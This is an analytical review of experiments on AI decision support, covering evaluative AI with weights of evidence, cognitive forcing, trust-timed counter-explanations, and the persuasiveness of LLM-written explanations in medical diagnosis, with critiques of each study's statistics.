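Miller illustrates the design with a doctor who has a magnified image of a skin lesion and some notes about the patient. The system highlights the three most plausible of seven possible diagnoses, including melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. The doctor suspects basal cell carcinoma and selects it. The system then lists the evidence for this diagnosis (the lesion's position on the back, its colour, some scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the lesion's asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour). The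 doctor can then look at the evidence on melanoma, or on a diagnosis the system did not highlight, before deciding.

Miller suggests producing the shortlist by highlighting every option whose probability is close to the highest, perhaps without showing the probabilities. The shortlist is still a form of advice. If the right diagnosis is missing from it, a busy doctor may never consider that diagnosis.

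*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a working tool for the same seven diagnoses. The user uploads an image and picks a diagnosis, and the software marks features of the image, with a number for how strongly each counts for or against that diagnosis. In one version the features have names, such as "regular pigmentation". In another the software finds the features without human labels and only numbers them, so users have to work out from example images what "Feature 3" is. With the best of three image classifiers, adding the evidence calculation barely reduced accuracy (the F1 score was about 80 either way). The researchers tested only the model, not whether the tool helps anyone diagnose.

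### Weight of evidence

The numbers in this tool are *weights of evidence*. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e,

weight = ln [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

The top of the fraction is how often the evidence appears when the hypothesis is true, and the bottom is how often it appears when the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it.

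Suppose a sign appears in 80% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones. Finding it contributes ln(0.80 ÷ 0.20) = ln 4 = 1.39 in favour of malignancy. Another sign appears in 30% of malignant lesions and 60% of benign ones, so it contributes ln(0.30 ÷ 0.60) = −0.69. A lesion with both signs has a total of 0.69, or ln 2, so together the signs double the odds of malignancy.

The total has to be added to the prior log odds, which describe how likely malignancy was before anyone looked for the signs. If 10% of such lesions are malignant, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the prior log odds are −2.20. Adding 0.69 gives −1.50, or odds of 2 to 9, which is a probability of 18%. The evidence favours malignancy on balance, but the lesion is still probably benign. A user who sees only the weights could easily miss this.

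Adding the weights is correct only if the signs are *conditionally independent*, meaning that malignant lesions with one sign are as likely to have the other as malignant lesions without it, and likewise for benign lesions. Suppose two signs, each found in 80% of malignant and 20% of benign lesions, always occur together. The second sign adds no information, but the sum would be 2.77 instead of 1.39. With the same prior, the calculated probability of malignancy would be 64% when it should be 31%.

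Features in real images often overlap. *Domain 2*, a page of materials for a skin cancer study that used the tool, lists seven features. Two are both labelled "irregular pigmentation", and a third is "dark irregular pigmentation". Another feature is hair, which may have a large weight but gives a doctor no information about the lesion. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) propose multiplying each feature's weight by the importance the user gives it. Hair would have an importance of zero.

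A weight of evidence is closely related to a feature attribution. When a model chooses between two options and treats its inputs as independent, its output is exactly the prior log odds plus the weights, so the weights are a faithful account of the model. Evaluative AI shows the weights for every option, while an ordinary explanation shows them only for the option the model ranks highest. With two options, this difference disappears, because evidence for one is equally strong evidence against the other.

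### A test with house prices

Le and colleagues tested the design on 302 people recruited online, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Participants saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location, and gave a probability for each price range. The AI was wrong about six of the houses. Each person saw one of three displays:

- the AI's recommendation and the weights of evidence for it
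- the same weights without the recommendation, so that people did not know which price range they referred to
- the weights for all three price ranges, viewed one range at a time, with no recommendation

The researchers scored answers with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability people gave their answer and the result (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower scores are better. For the displays with no recommendation, the researchers measured overreliance and underreliance by checking whether people's answers matched the AI's hidden prediction.

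| Display | Brier score | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with its evidence | 0.290 | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Evidence with the recommendation hidden | 0.295 | 54.2% | 41.2% |
| Evidence for every option | 0.267 | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Evidence for every option reduced overreliance by about 21 percentage points compared with a recommendation, but raised underreliance by about seven. With a recommendation, people's answers matched the AI's 82% of the time when it was right and 74% when it was wrong, a gap of eight points. With evidence for every option, the figures were 76% and 53%, a gap of 22. The wider gap shows that people had not simply become more sceptical of the AI.

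Hiding the recommendation seems to account for the drop in overreliance, because the drop was just as large when people saw only the unlabelled weights. But those people also missed far more of the AI's right answers, probably because they couldn't tell which option the evidence was for. Showing the weights for all the options prevented most of these extra misses.

Le and colleagues did not test people without AI, so the experiment can't show whether any of the displays helped. They also didn't test a recommendation combined with evidence for every option, which might have kept underreliance low while still exposing the AI's weak cases. All three Brier scores are worse than 0.25, the score people would get by always giving their chosen answer a 50% chance. People were overconfident with every display, though the task was unusually hard because the researchers chose so many houses that the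 AI got wrong.

In a second experiment, 95 new participants explained each answer in writing. On 10 of the 12 houses, those with evidence for every option referred to the evidence more often than the other groups did. Some noticed when the evidence for two price ranges was about equally strong and relied on their own knowledge of houses instead. But they had little protection when the evidence was misleading. For one house, every weight supported a medium price and some counted strongly against a high one. All the participants chose medium, but the actual price was high.

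### A test with incomes

Kornowicz (2024) got a less encouraging result in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age, education and part-time work. Participants earned up to £6 on top of a £3 fee, depending on their Brier score. Each participant's four individuals came from a pool of 20, and the AI, a simple statistical model, was right about 15 of the 20.

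One group had no AI. The other groups saw a recommendation, evidence, or both, or had two buttons that revealed the evidence for and against. Kornowicz treats the version with buttons as evaluative AI because it lets people choose what to look at. He produced the evidence by separating the SHAP scores that raised the estimate from those that lowered it, then showing them as charts and text.

| Group | Brier score | Seconds per decision | Workload rating |
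|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 | 0.264 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 | 0.275 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 | 0.292 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 | 0.270 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 | 0.280 |

Kornowicz had predicted that evaluative AI would lead to the best estimates, but the group using it had the worst average score. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.154, corrected for multiple tests), so the experiment does not show that evaluative AI made estimates worse. Each person made only four estimates, so the experiment could also have missed a real difference in either direction.

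Of the 91 people with the buttons, 57 (63%) opened both sides of the evidence for all four individuals, usually opening the two sides within a few seconds of each other. Kornowicz calls this superficial engagement. That seems a little harsh on those who opened everything, since clicks don't show how carefully they read. But more than a third skipped some of the evidence even with money at stake.

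When participants described how they had made their estimates, 92% of those without AI mentioned at least one characteristic of the individuals, compared with 55% of those with the buttons and between 51% and 66% in the other groups with AI. Kornowicz suggests that people left part of the thinking to the AI. If so, evaluative AI did not prevent this, although that is one of its main purposes.

People with the buttons took about ten seconds longer per decision than those who saw only a recommendation, but they did not rate the task as significantly more demanding. Miller had expected evaluative AI to require more mental effort. In the house-price experiment, people also rated evidence for every option as no more demanding than a recommendation and took no longer over it, but the recommendation in that experiment came with evidence to read as well. Evidence for every option didn't make them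 feel more in control either, which is surprising because Miller considers control a major advantage of the design.

### Why do the results differ?

The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the house-price experiment, the recommendation came with evidence, and the display without a recommendation already showed some evidence. The closest equivalents in the income experiment are the group with a recommendation and evidence (0.201) and the group with evidence only (0.185). The group without the recommendation also did better here, by 0.016 (compared with 0.023 in the house-price experiment), although this difference could easily be due to chance. The disappointing score in the income experiment came from the group that had to ask for the evidence.

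The income task was also less suited to evaluative AI. In the house-price experiment, it helped participants to see that a second option had nearly as much support as the first. Participants in the income task could not do this because there were only two possible answers. They also had 20 characteristics to consider instead of six.

The AI's accuracy may matter more than any of these differences. It was wrong half the time about the houses, so a display that made people less likely to follow it had a large advantage. In the income experiment it was wrong about a quarter of the time, so discouraging people from following it was less useful. Kornowicz did not measure overreliance or underreliance, so evaluative AI may have reduced one and increased the other with little effect on the overall score.

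More recent work has used Miller's idea of evaluative AI without settling the disagreement. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) uses it to frame a long-running clinical case study, but does not include a controlled comparison with recommendations. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, discusses evaluative AI but supplies evidence with every explanation. A useful replication would offer three or more options, vary the AI's accuracy, and test the recommendation and the evidence separately and together.

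### When the AI is much better than the user

The main objection to evaluative AI is that withholding a good recommendation makes people less accurate when the AI is much more accurate than they are. The house-price results allow a rough estimate of when this would happen. Le and colleagues' formula for overreliance counts every wrong answer people gave when the AI was wrong, so their figures also show how often people were right. The table applies those figures to a more accurate AI, assuming that people would respond to its right and wrong predictions as before.

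| AI is right in | People right with a recommendation | People right with evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases (as tested) | 54% | 61% |
| 75% of cases | 68% | 68% |
| 90% of cases | 77% | 73% |

The advantage of evaluative AI disappears once the AI is right about 76% of the time, because people then lose more by missing its right answers than they gain by avoiding its wrong ones. The AI in the income experiment was right 75% of the time, close to that threshold, so on this estimate the lack of a clear difference there is unsurprising. If the AI were right 90% of the time, both groups would do much worse than if they had accepted all its answers.

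This calculation may be unfair to evaluative AI. Le and colleagues chose equal numbers of high-confidence and low-confidence wrong predictions. A well-calibrated model makes most of its mistakes when its confidence is low, and the evidence for several options is then likely to look similar, which warns users. People might also learn to follow the evidence more closely if they found that it was usually right, but neither experiment tested this.

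Miller replies that he intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with serious consequences. This answers the objection for a bank that processes thousands of small loans. It is less convincing for a doctor with a rare and dangerous case, because the patient would still be worse off if the doctor missed a diagnosis that the system could have named correctly. Evaluative AI makes more sense when the doctor has information that the model lacks, such as how a lesion has changed since the last visit, and can weigh it against the evidence the system presents.

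Designers can also give users a shortlist of options that deserve attention, instead of a single recommendation or none. Kornowicz cites an experiment by Cresswell and colleagues in which people classified images more accurately when they saw a list of likely answers. The list came from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that makes the list long enough to include the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. The list is short when the evidence for the model's answer is strong and longer when it isn't, so users get most of the benefit of a strong model and some warning of when to rely on their own judgement.

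## Does it help when the AI responds to the user's own answer?

Evaluative AI need not recommend an answer. Other designs still give a recommendation but fit its timing or wording to what the user already thinks. Their designers have three goals: a better decision now, fewer AI errors accepted, and a user who later decides better without the AI. A design can achieve one goal and miss the others. For example, if a clerk rejects a wrong recommendation and then makes a different mistake, overreliance falls but the decision is no better.

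### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt doctors' snap judgements. They suspected that people rarely assess each explanation an AI gives, and instead form a general idea of when to follow the AI.

They showed 199 people photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then a substitute with a similar flavour and fewer carbohydrates, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested substitutes, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. It was right about the main ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked that ingredient, so participants could catch the mistake by comparing its list with the photograph.

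The experiment included three forcing designs:

- *On demand*: the advice appeared only if participants clicked a button.
- *Update*: participants answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- *Wait*: participants saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image, and then the advice.

In two simpler designs, the advice and explanation appeared at once. One of these designs also showed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. Participants also judged some meals without AI.

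When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, participants accepted its choice 64% of the time with the simpler designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the simpler designs and 27% with forcing. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing undid less than half of the harm. For the complete decision, which included the substitute, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

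Forcing also failed to raise accuracy across all the meals. Participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. These averages imply that they followed right advice about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. The gap between following right and wrong advice therefore grew from about 8 points to 19, which suggests that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. But the AI was right three times out of four, so the small drop in following right advice cancelled most of the benefit from the larger drop in following wrong advice.

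The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show whether answering first works better than waiting.

In the direct comparison, participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale) but no more difficult, and the differences in trust and preference were not significant. According to the abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The evidence for this trade-off comes mostly from correlations, in which higher trust and preference went with worse performance when the AI was wrong. Those correlations could appear with any design, since people who trust an AI are more likely to follow it.

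Buçinca and colleagues also measured *need for cognition*, how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants at the median. Forcing reduced overreliance on the main ingredient from 77% to 57% in the upper half and from 50% to 37% in the lower half, though the drop in the lower half was not statistically significant. The researchers warn that forcing may widen the gap between people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who don't.

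This is possible, but the evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient, by 21 points in the upper half and 17 in the lower. Their gains differed more on the complete decision, where correct answers rose from 2% to 11% in the upper half and from 3% to 6% in the lower. However, the researchers analysed each half separately, so the results do not establish that one gained more than the other.

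### Predicting the user's answer

A contrastive explanation compares the AI's choice with an alternative, such as the user's own answer. The system can ask for that answer, but this adds a step, and people tend to dislike getting advice after they have decided. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) had the system predict the user's answer instead.

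Their participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One, Natalie, is 62, does little exercise, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system scores each exercise by how well it matches her fitness, goals and preferences, and gives each kind of match a weight. It uses two sets of weights, one learned from an exercise expert's rankings and the other from laypeople's choices.

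Suppose pilates scores 0.5 for muscle and 1 for flexibility, while resistance training scores 1 for muscle and 0 for flexibility (these figures are invented). If laypeople's choices imply weights of 3 for muscle and 1 for flexibility, resistance training beats pilates by 3 to 2.5, so the system predicts that the user will choose it. If the expert's weights are 2 and 2, pilates wins by 3 to 2, and the system recommends it.

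To explain the disagreement, the system compares the two exercises goal by goal, using the expert's weights:

- muscle: 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1, which favours resistance training
- flexibility: 2 × (1 − 0) = +2, which favours pilates

GPT-4 then turns these differences into an explanation for the user: many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. A one-sided explanation would instead list everything that makes pilates suitable, including points on which the two exercises are equal.

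The analysis covered 628 people, who chose exercises for five characters on their own, then for 14 with one kind of support, and then for five more on their own. The simulated AI was right about 10 of the 14. The table gives the averages, adjusted for how well people did at the start.

| Support | Right with support | Wrong advice accepted | Right afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | about 30% | n/a | 32% |
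| One-sided explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with predicted answer | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with user's own answer | 57% | 59% | 43% |

All three kinds of AI support improved decisions by about the same amount while people used them, and people accepted wrong advice equally often with each. Only the contrast with a predicted answer led to significantly better decisions afterwards than the one-sided explanation. So the content of an explanation can affect what people learn even when it has no effect on reliance. Better skills might help people catch AI errors in future, but the experiment didn't test this because participants had no AI in the final test.

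The gain over one-sided explanations was eight percentage points on a five-question test, or less than half a question per person, and the researchers measured it immediately. How much the prediction contributed is also unclear. People who saw a contrast with a randomly chosen exercise scored 41%, compared with 47% for those who saw a contrast with the predicted one, and the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.09). The comparison with no AI may be too favourable to the AI, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% with AI support but apparently not those who did so without it.

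Buçinca and colleagues offer two reasons why contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance. When the AI was wrong, the alternative in the predicted contrast was an even worse exercise, so users who compared the two had good reason to pick the AI's. When the contrast came after users had given their own answer, they read a direct argument that their answer was inferior. The researchers think this made the wrong advice more persuasive and cancelled the benefit of answering first.

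Two features of the experiment may also have contributed. The AI's wrong suggestion was the mistake that laypeople seemed most likely to make, so some participants would have chosen it without any advice. The researchers still counted these choices as overreliance, but asking people to answer first can't prevent a mistake they would make on their own. Participants also knew less about this task, and cognitive forcing can only get people to use knowledge they have. On the cases where the AI was wrong, people without it were right 29% of the time, compared with 49% for the main ingredient in the meal experiment.

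### Do people learn from advice?

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) studied learning by asking people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each participant answered three questions about each of eight facts, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. The first question tested what they already knew, the second came with some kind of support, and the third tested what they had learned.

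The researchers ran three experiments, each with a different kind of AI support. In every experiment, participants also answered some questions without AI and then found out whether they were right, with or without an explanation of the relevant fact. The table shows learning as a share of the possible improvement, so someone who goes from 50% right to 75% scores 0.5.

| AI support tested | Learning with AI support | Learning with right-or-wrong feedback | Learning with explained feedback |
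|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer, then recommendation and explanation | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation without recommendation | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of AI support helped people answer the current question. But when the support included a recommendation, people learned no more than they did from right-or-wrong feedback, even if they had answered first. When they got an explanation without a recommendation, they learned about as much as they did from feedback that included an explanation. For example, they read that avocados contain a lot of fat and had to work out from that which meal to choose. A replication found the same result.

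The explanations were worded the same, so it is less clear why people learned from explained feedback but not from advice that followed their own answer. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may take feedback more seriously than optional advice, or may accept or reject a recommendation without using the explanation. Certainty may also matter, since the feedback showed participants whether they were right, while the advice came from an AI they had been told could be wrong.

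This AI was always right, so the experiments could not test whether people would accept its errors. They show that contrast alone is not enough for learning. There were only two meals to choose from, so every explanation of why one was the better answer was also a reason against the other. Yet people did not learn from these explanations when they came with a recommendation. The benefit in the exercise experiment may therefore depend on something more specific, such as addressing a common misconception, or on the larger number of options and cases.

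Explanations without recommendations also helped participants with a high need for cognition more than the rest, with learning scores of 0.39 and 0.26 respectively. The two groups learned similar amounts from feedback.

### Arguing against the advice when trust is high

*Adjust for Trust* describes experiments in which the user's trust determined whether an explanation appeared. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Participants were either laypeople answering science questions or doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms.

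Doctors' trust in the AI predicted both accepting its wrong diagnoses and rejecting its right ones. Doctors who disagreed with the AI switched to its wrong diagnosis 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected its right diagnosis 68% of the time when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

One group saw a *counter-explanation* whenever their trust was above 8. In each one, GPT-4o gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. When trust was this high, overreliance was 10 to 23% lower than in a group that saw no explanations, and final decisions were 8 to 20% more accurate. A third group saw counter-explanations with every piece of advice and benefited less. When the AI was overconfident, this group did worse at high trust than people who saw no explanations. The researchers think that people may stop examining counter-explanations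 that always appear.

The counter-explanations seem to have done more than make people suspicious of the AI. The sum of overreliance and underreliance fell by 19 to 36%, a larger reduction than for overreliance alone, so in at least one setting people must also have rejected correct advice less often. The wording may explain this, because the example in the paper gives reasons for the AI's diagnosis before mentioning another possibility.

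Explanations that supported the AI's answer reduced underreliance by 13 to 31% when they appeared only at moments of low trust (below 5), but doctors who saw them every time became less accurate. On the science questions, a forced ten-second pause at moments of high trust also improved decisions without any explanation, so some of the benefit of counter-explanations may come from slowing people down.

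These results are promising, but each group had only 20 or 30 people. The largest gains also come from comparing people at moments of high or low trust, and the explanations themselves could have changed who reached those moments and on which problems. When the researchers counted every problem on which people initially disagreed with the AI, counter-explanations timed to trust still helped in almost all comparisons, but by less. The method is hard to apply outside an experiment because the system has to keep asking users how much they trust it. The researchers tried to infer trust from behaviour instead, but their estimates were not accurate enough. Participants also found out after every problem whether the AI had been right, whereas a clerk deciding on a loan can't find that out after each decision.

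### Checking a plan and a draft

Many tasks people now give AI have no single answer to compare with their own. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on AI-assisted writing, where users had to judge a plan and the draft based on it. The 214 participants reviewed the AI's work on five tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers planted an error, such as a missing step, in three of the plans, and each error carried over into the draft.

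Participants first rated how ready the work was. One group then answered *assumption prompts*, which asked what the AI had taken for granted in a step of its plan. Another answered *what-if prompts*, which asked them to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. (What-if prompts are about the AI's plan, unlike counterfactuals about a model's inputs.) A third group answered both, and a fourth answered neither. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted errors.

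Overreliance, or accepting work that contains an error, was lowest with assumption prompts and highest with what-if prompts. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no prompts. The experiment therefore supports choosing assumption prompts over what-if prompts, but it does not show that assumption prompts reduce overreliance compared with no prompts.

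Further analysis in the paper makes even this uncertain. People with assumption prompts judged the work most accurately in the raw results, but they were the least accurate in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks. In that model, their odds of judging the work accurately were less than half those of people with no prompts. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent, although the results are opposite.

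The model may have been predicting inaccurate judgements, in which case the researchers read its results the wrong way round. The model also reverses another raw result, that people judged tasks with errors less accurately than tasks without them. If the researchers did misread the model, the adjusted results would favour assumption prompts over no prompts. Until the researchers resolve the contradiction, the ranking of the prompts is tentative.

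The two prompts also differed in how much help they gave. For the assumption prompts, GPT-4o wrote possible assumptions for each step of the plan, and participants could choose from these or write their own. The what-if prompts used a fixed template. The assumption prompts may therefore have worked because they hinted at where to look, not because thinking about assumptions is more useful than imagining alternatives. Participants rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either one alone, but the group that answered both did not accept significantly fewer errors than any other group.

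## What changes when a language model writes the explanation?

In *Adjust for Trust*, GPT-4o wrote counter-explanations meant to give users reasons to doubt the AI. More often, a language model writes explanations that support the AI's answer, and they are fluent whether or not the answer is right.

Suppose a clerk asks a chatbot whether to approve a loan, gets the answer "no" and asks why. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word, or part of a word, from the text so far. When the clerk asks why, that text includes the application and the chatbot's own "no", and the model continues it with reasons that would plausibly follow. It might cite a short employment history because people often give that reason when they refuse loans. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the stated reason is the one that produced the "no".

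Advait Sarkar makes this argument in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024). He calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. He thinks they can encourage critical thinking but can't help anyone understand the model. The argument is strongest when the reasons come after the answer. If the model writes out its steps first, those steps can affect the answer, because the model predicts the answer partly from them. They may still leave out other influences on it.

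Some experiments explicitly separate the answer from the reasons given for it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to explain why an answer was correct, once for the right answer to each question and once for a wrong one, and got a reasoned paragraph both times. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, used one neural network to diagnose skin conditions and a language model, GPT-4V, to write the reasons. GPT-4V's text can't faithfully describe how the other network reached its diagnosis. If the text helps people tell right diagnoses from wrong ones, it must do so by helping them check the diagnosis, which is Fok and Weld's requirement of verifiability.

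### Written reasons for a skin diagnosis

Xu and colleagues first tested 623 people with no medical background. Each person classified 12 photographs as melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was wrong about two of them. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation, which was a heatmap, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or text written by GPT-4V. The table shows how much accuracy changed with the AI's help, in percentage points.

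| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Of the four displays, the written explanation produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. Compared with the bare prediction, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. It had the best overall result because the AI was right five times out of six. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, the explanation would do more harm than good once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%. The extra loss on wrong advice was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the overall differences between the displays were not.

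Right explanations were probably more persuasive than wrong ones, although the table may seem to show the opposite. Unaided, people were right about 70% of the time. If that was true both of the images the AI got right and of those it got wrong, they disagreed with the AI on 30% of the first and 70% of the second, so the AI had far more chances to mislead them than to correct them. On that assumption, the text changed people's minds in about 45% of disagreements when the AI was right and 30% when it was wrong, compared with 29% and 21% for the prediction alone. These rough estimates suggest that the text made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, but no worse at telling the two apart.

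Text explanations persuaded people even when they were poor. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and for how much it could support a diagnosis. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people's accuracy was about 12 points higher with text than with heatmaps and 9 points higher than with similar images. Being persuaded helped in these cases because the AI was right, but people may also follow poor explanations when it is wrong.

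In one of the misleading cases, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. The explanation cited a mismatch between the two halves of the mole, which is a warning sign of melanoma. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely invented such signs, but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. A lay reader would see the asymmetry in the photograph and might feel that they had verified the explanation. But harmless moles can be asymmetrical too, and the reader has no way of knowing how much weight to give the sign.

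The researchers note that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. More tentative explanations might have persuaded fewer people, so the effect may not be the same size with other systems.

### Are physicians protected by what they know?

A second experiment tested 153 primary care physicians on a much harder task, naming the disease in a photograph without a list to choose from. *Nature Medicine* published both experiments under a new title in August 2026. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that, in the published version, physicians' accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written explanations and by 25.8 points with the prediction alone.

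Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article from MIT's news office, that clinicians did best with only a prediction. That is true of the averages, but the difference of about eight points was not statistically significant (p = 0.268 in the preprint). The experiment therefore gives no evidence that written reasons improved physicians' accuracy, and only weak evidence that they reduced it.

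Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. But working alone, the physicians put the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have relied on bad advice without changing the score. The lay people started at 70% on a choice between two options, so their accuracy could fall much further.

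A comparison with 320 medical students on the physicians' task is fairer. Xu and colleagues call people "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right, and more of the students than of the physicians fit this definition. This supports the idea that expertise helps, but the label also fits someone who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis and then made a different mistake, so it partly measures skill. The same problem affects their finding that deferential people were less accurate before they saw any advice.

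Physicians' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy when they had written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than when they worked without AI (0.08). This could be useful in a clinic, where a doctor who feels unsure can order a test or consult a specialist.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, stresses that this order made even physicians defer more, especially when the answer came with a written explanation. In the preprint, among physicians given written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI answered first. But the 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, or about 19 per condition, so the difference is about four physicians. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy.

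### Text compared with a heatmap

Lay people might follow written reasons simply because they can't judge them. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each of 80 X-rays, an AI named one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The AI was right 70% of the time.

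Each participant used four versions of the system: one with no explanation, one with a heatmap, one with a written explanation, and one with both. A model trained on radiologists' reports wrote the explanations. It described whatever finding the system had already predicted, so it could produce a professional-sounding account of a finding that was not there.

Across all the X-rays, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw only the text were less accurate than those who saw only the heatmap (by 6.2%) and those who saw both (by 7.3%). Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they saw only the text, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other kinds of explanation.

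Most participants did not notice this drawback. Text alone had the best average ranking of the four versions, and heatmaps alone had the worst. Participants also thought the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although all four versions were equally accurate by design. As with counterfactuals in the stroke study, the version people liked better was not the one that best protected them from the AI's errors.

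Kayser and colleagues also asked three experienced radiologists to rate how much of each explanation was factually correct. More accurate explanations helped when the AI was right but did harm when it was wrong. When the AI's finding was wrong but the text was mostly accurate, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation. A text can correctly describe a shadow's position and size and still be wrong about what the shadow means. Removing false details from written explanations would therefore not be enough to prevent overreliance, and could make some wrong answers more convincing.

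Showing text and a heatmap together helped when good explanations accompanied correct findings and poor explanations accompanied wrong ones. People were then 6.3% more accurate than with no explanation and 7.1% more accurate than with text alone, possibly because the heatmap shows where to look for what the text describes, which makes a mismatch between the two easier to notice. But when the quality of the explanation did not match that of the advice, the combination seemed to lower accuracy (by 3.9%, p = 0.06), and a doctor using the system can't tell in advance which kind of case it is.

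### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

The texts in these experiments each defended a single conclusion. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), compared this with other formats. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and at least one scan, and asked for a diagnosis in the radiologists' own words. One group worked alone. The others saw one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4:

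- a plain answer with little or no explanation
- a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification
- a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*

In one case, a 59-year-old woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass in that eye and signs of cancer in other organs. The step-by-step text correctly linked her blindness to a cancer that had started in the eye and spread. The first diagnosis on the list was a cancer that had started elsewhere and spread to the eye.

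Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a plain answer, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues think the steps helped the radiologists judge whether the advice was right. If so, radiologists who saw the steps should have rejected more of GPT-4's mistakes. The table shows how often each group's diagnosis matched GPT-4's, with the top entry of the list counted as its diagnosis. "Sound" and "flawed" refer to the explanation.

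| Advice | Right diagnosis, sound | Right diagnosis, flawed | Wrong diagnosis, sound | Wrong diagnosis, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists accepted GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often when it gave a step-by-step explanation as when it gave a plain answer. The two formats differed most clearly when the diagnosis was right but the explanation was flawed. In those cases, radiologists who saw the steps followed GPT-4 more often, so the flaws did not make them more suspicious. The steps may have made right answers more convincing, but there is no evidence here that they helped anyone catch a wrong one.

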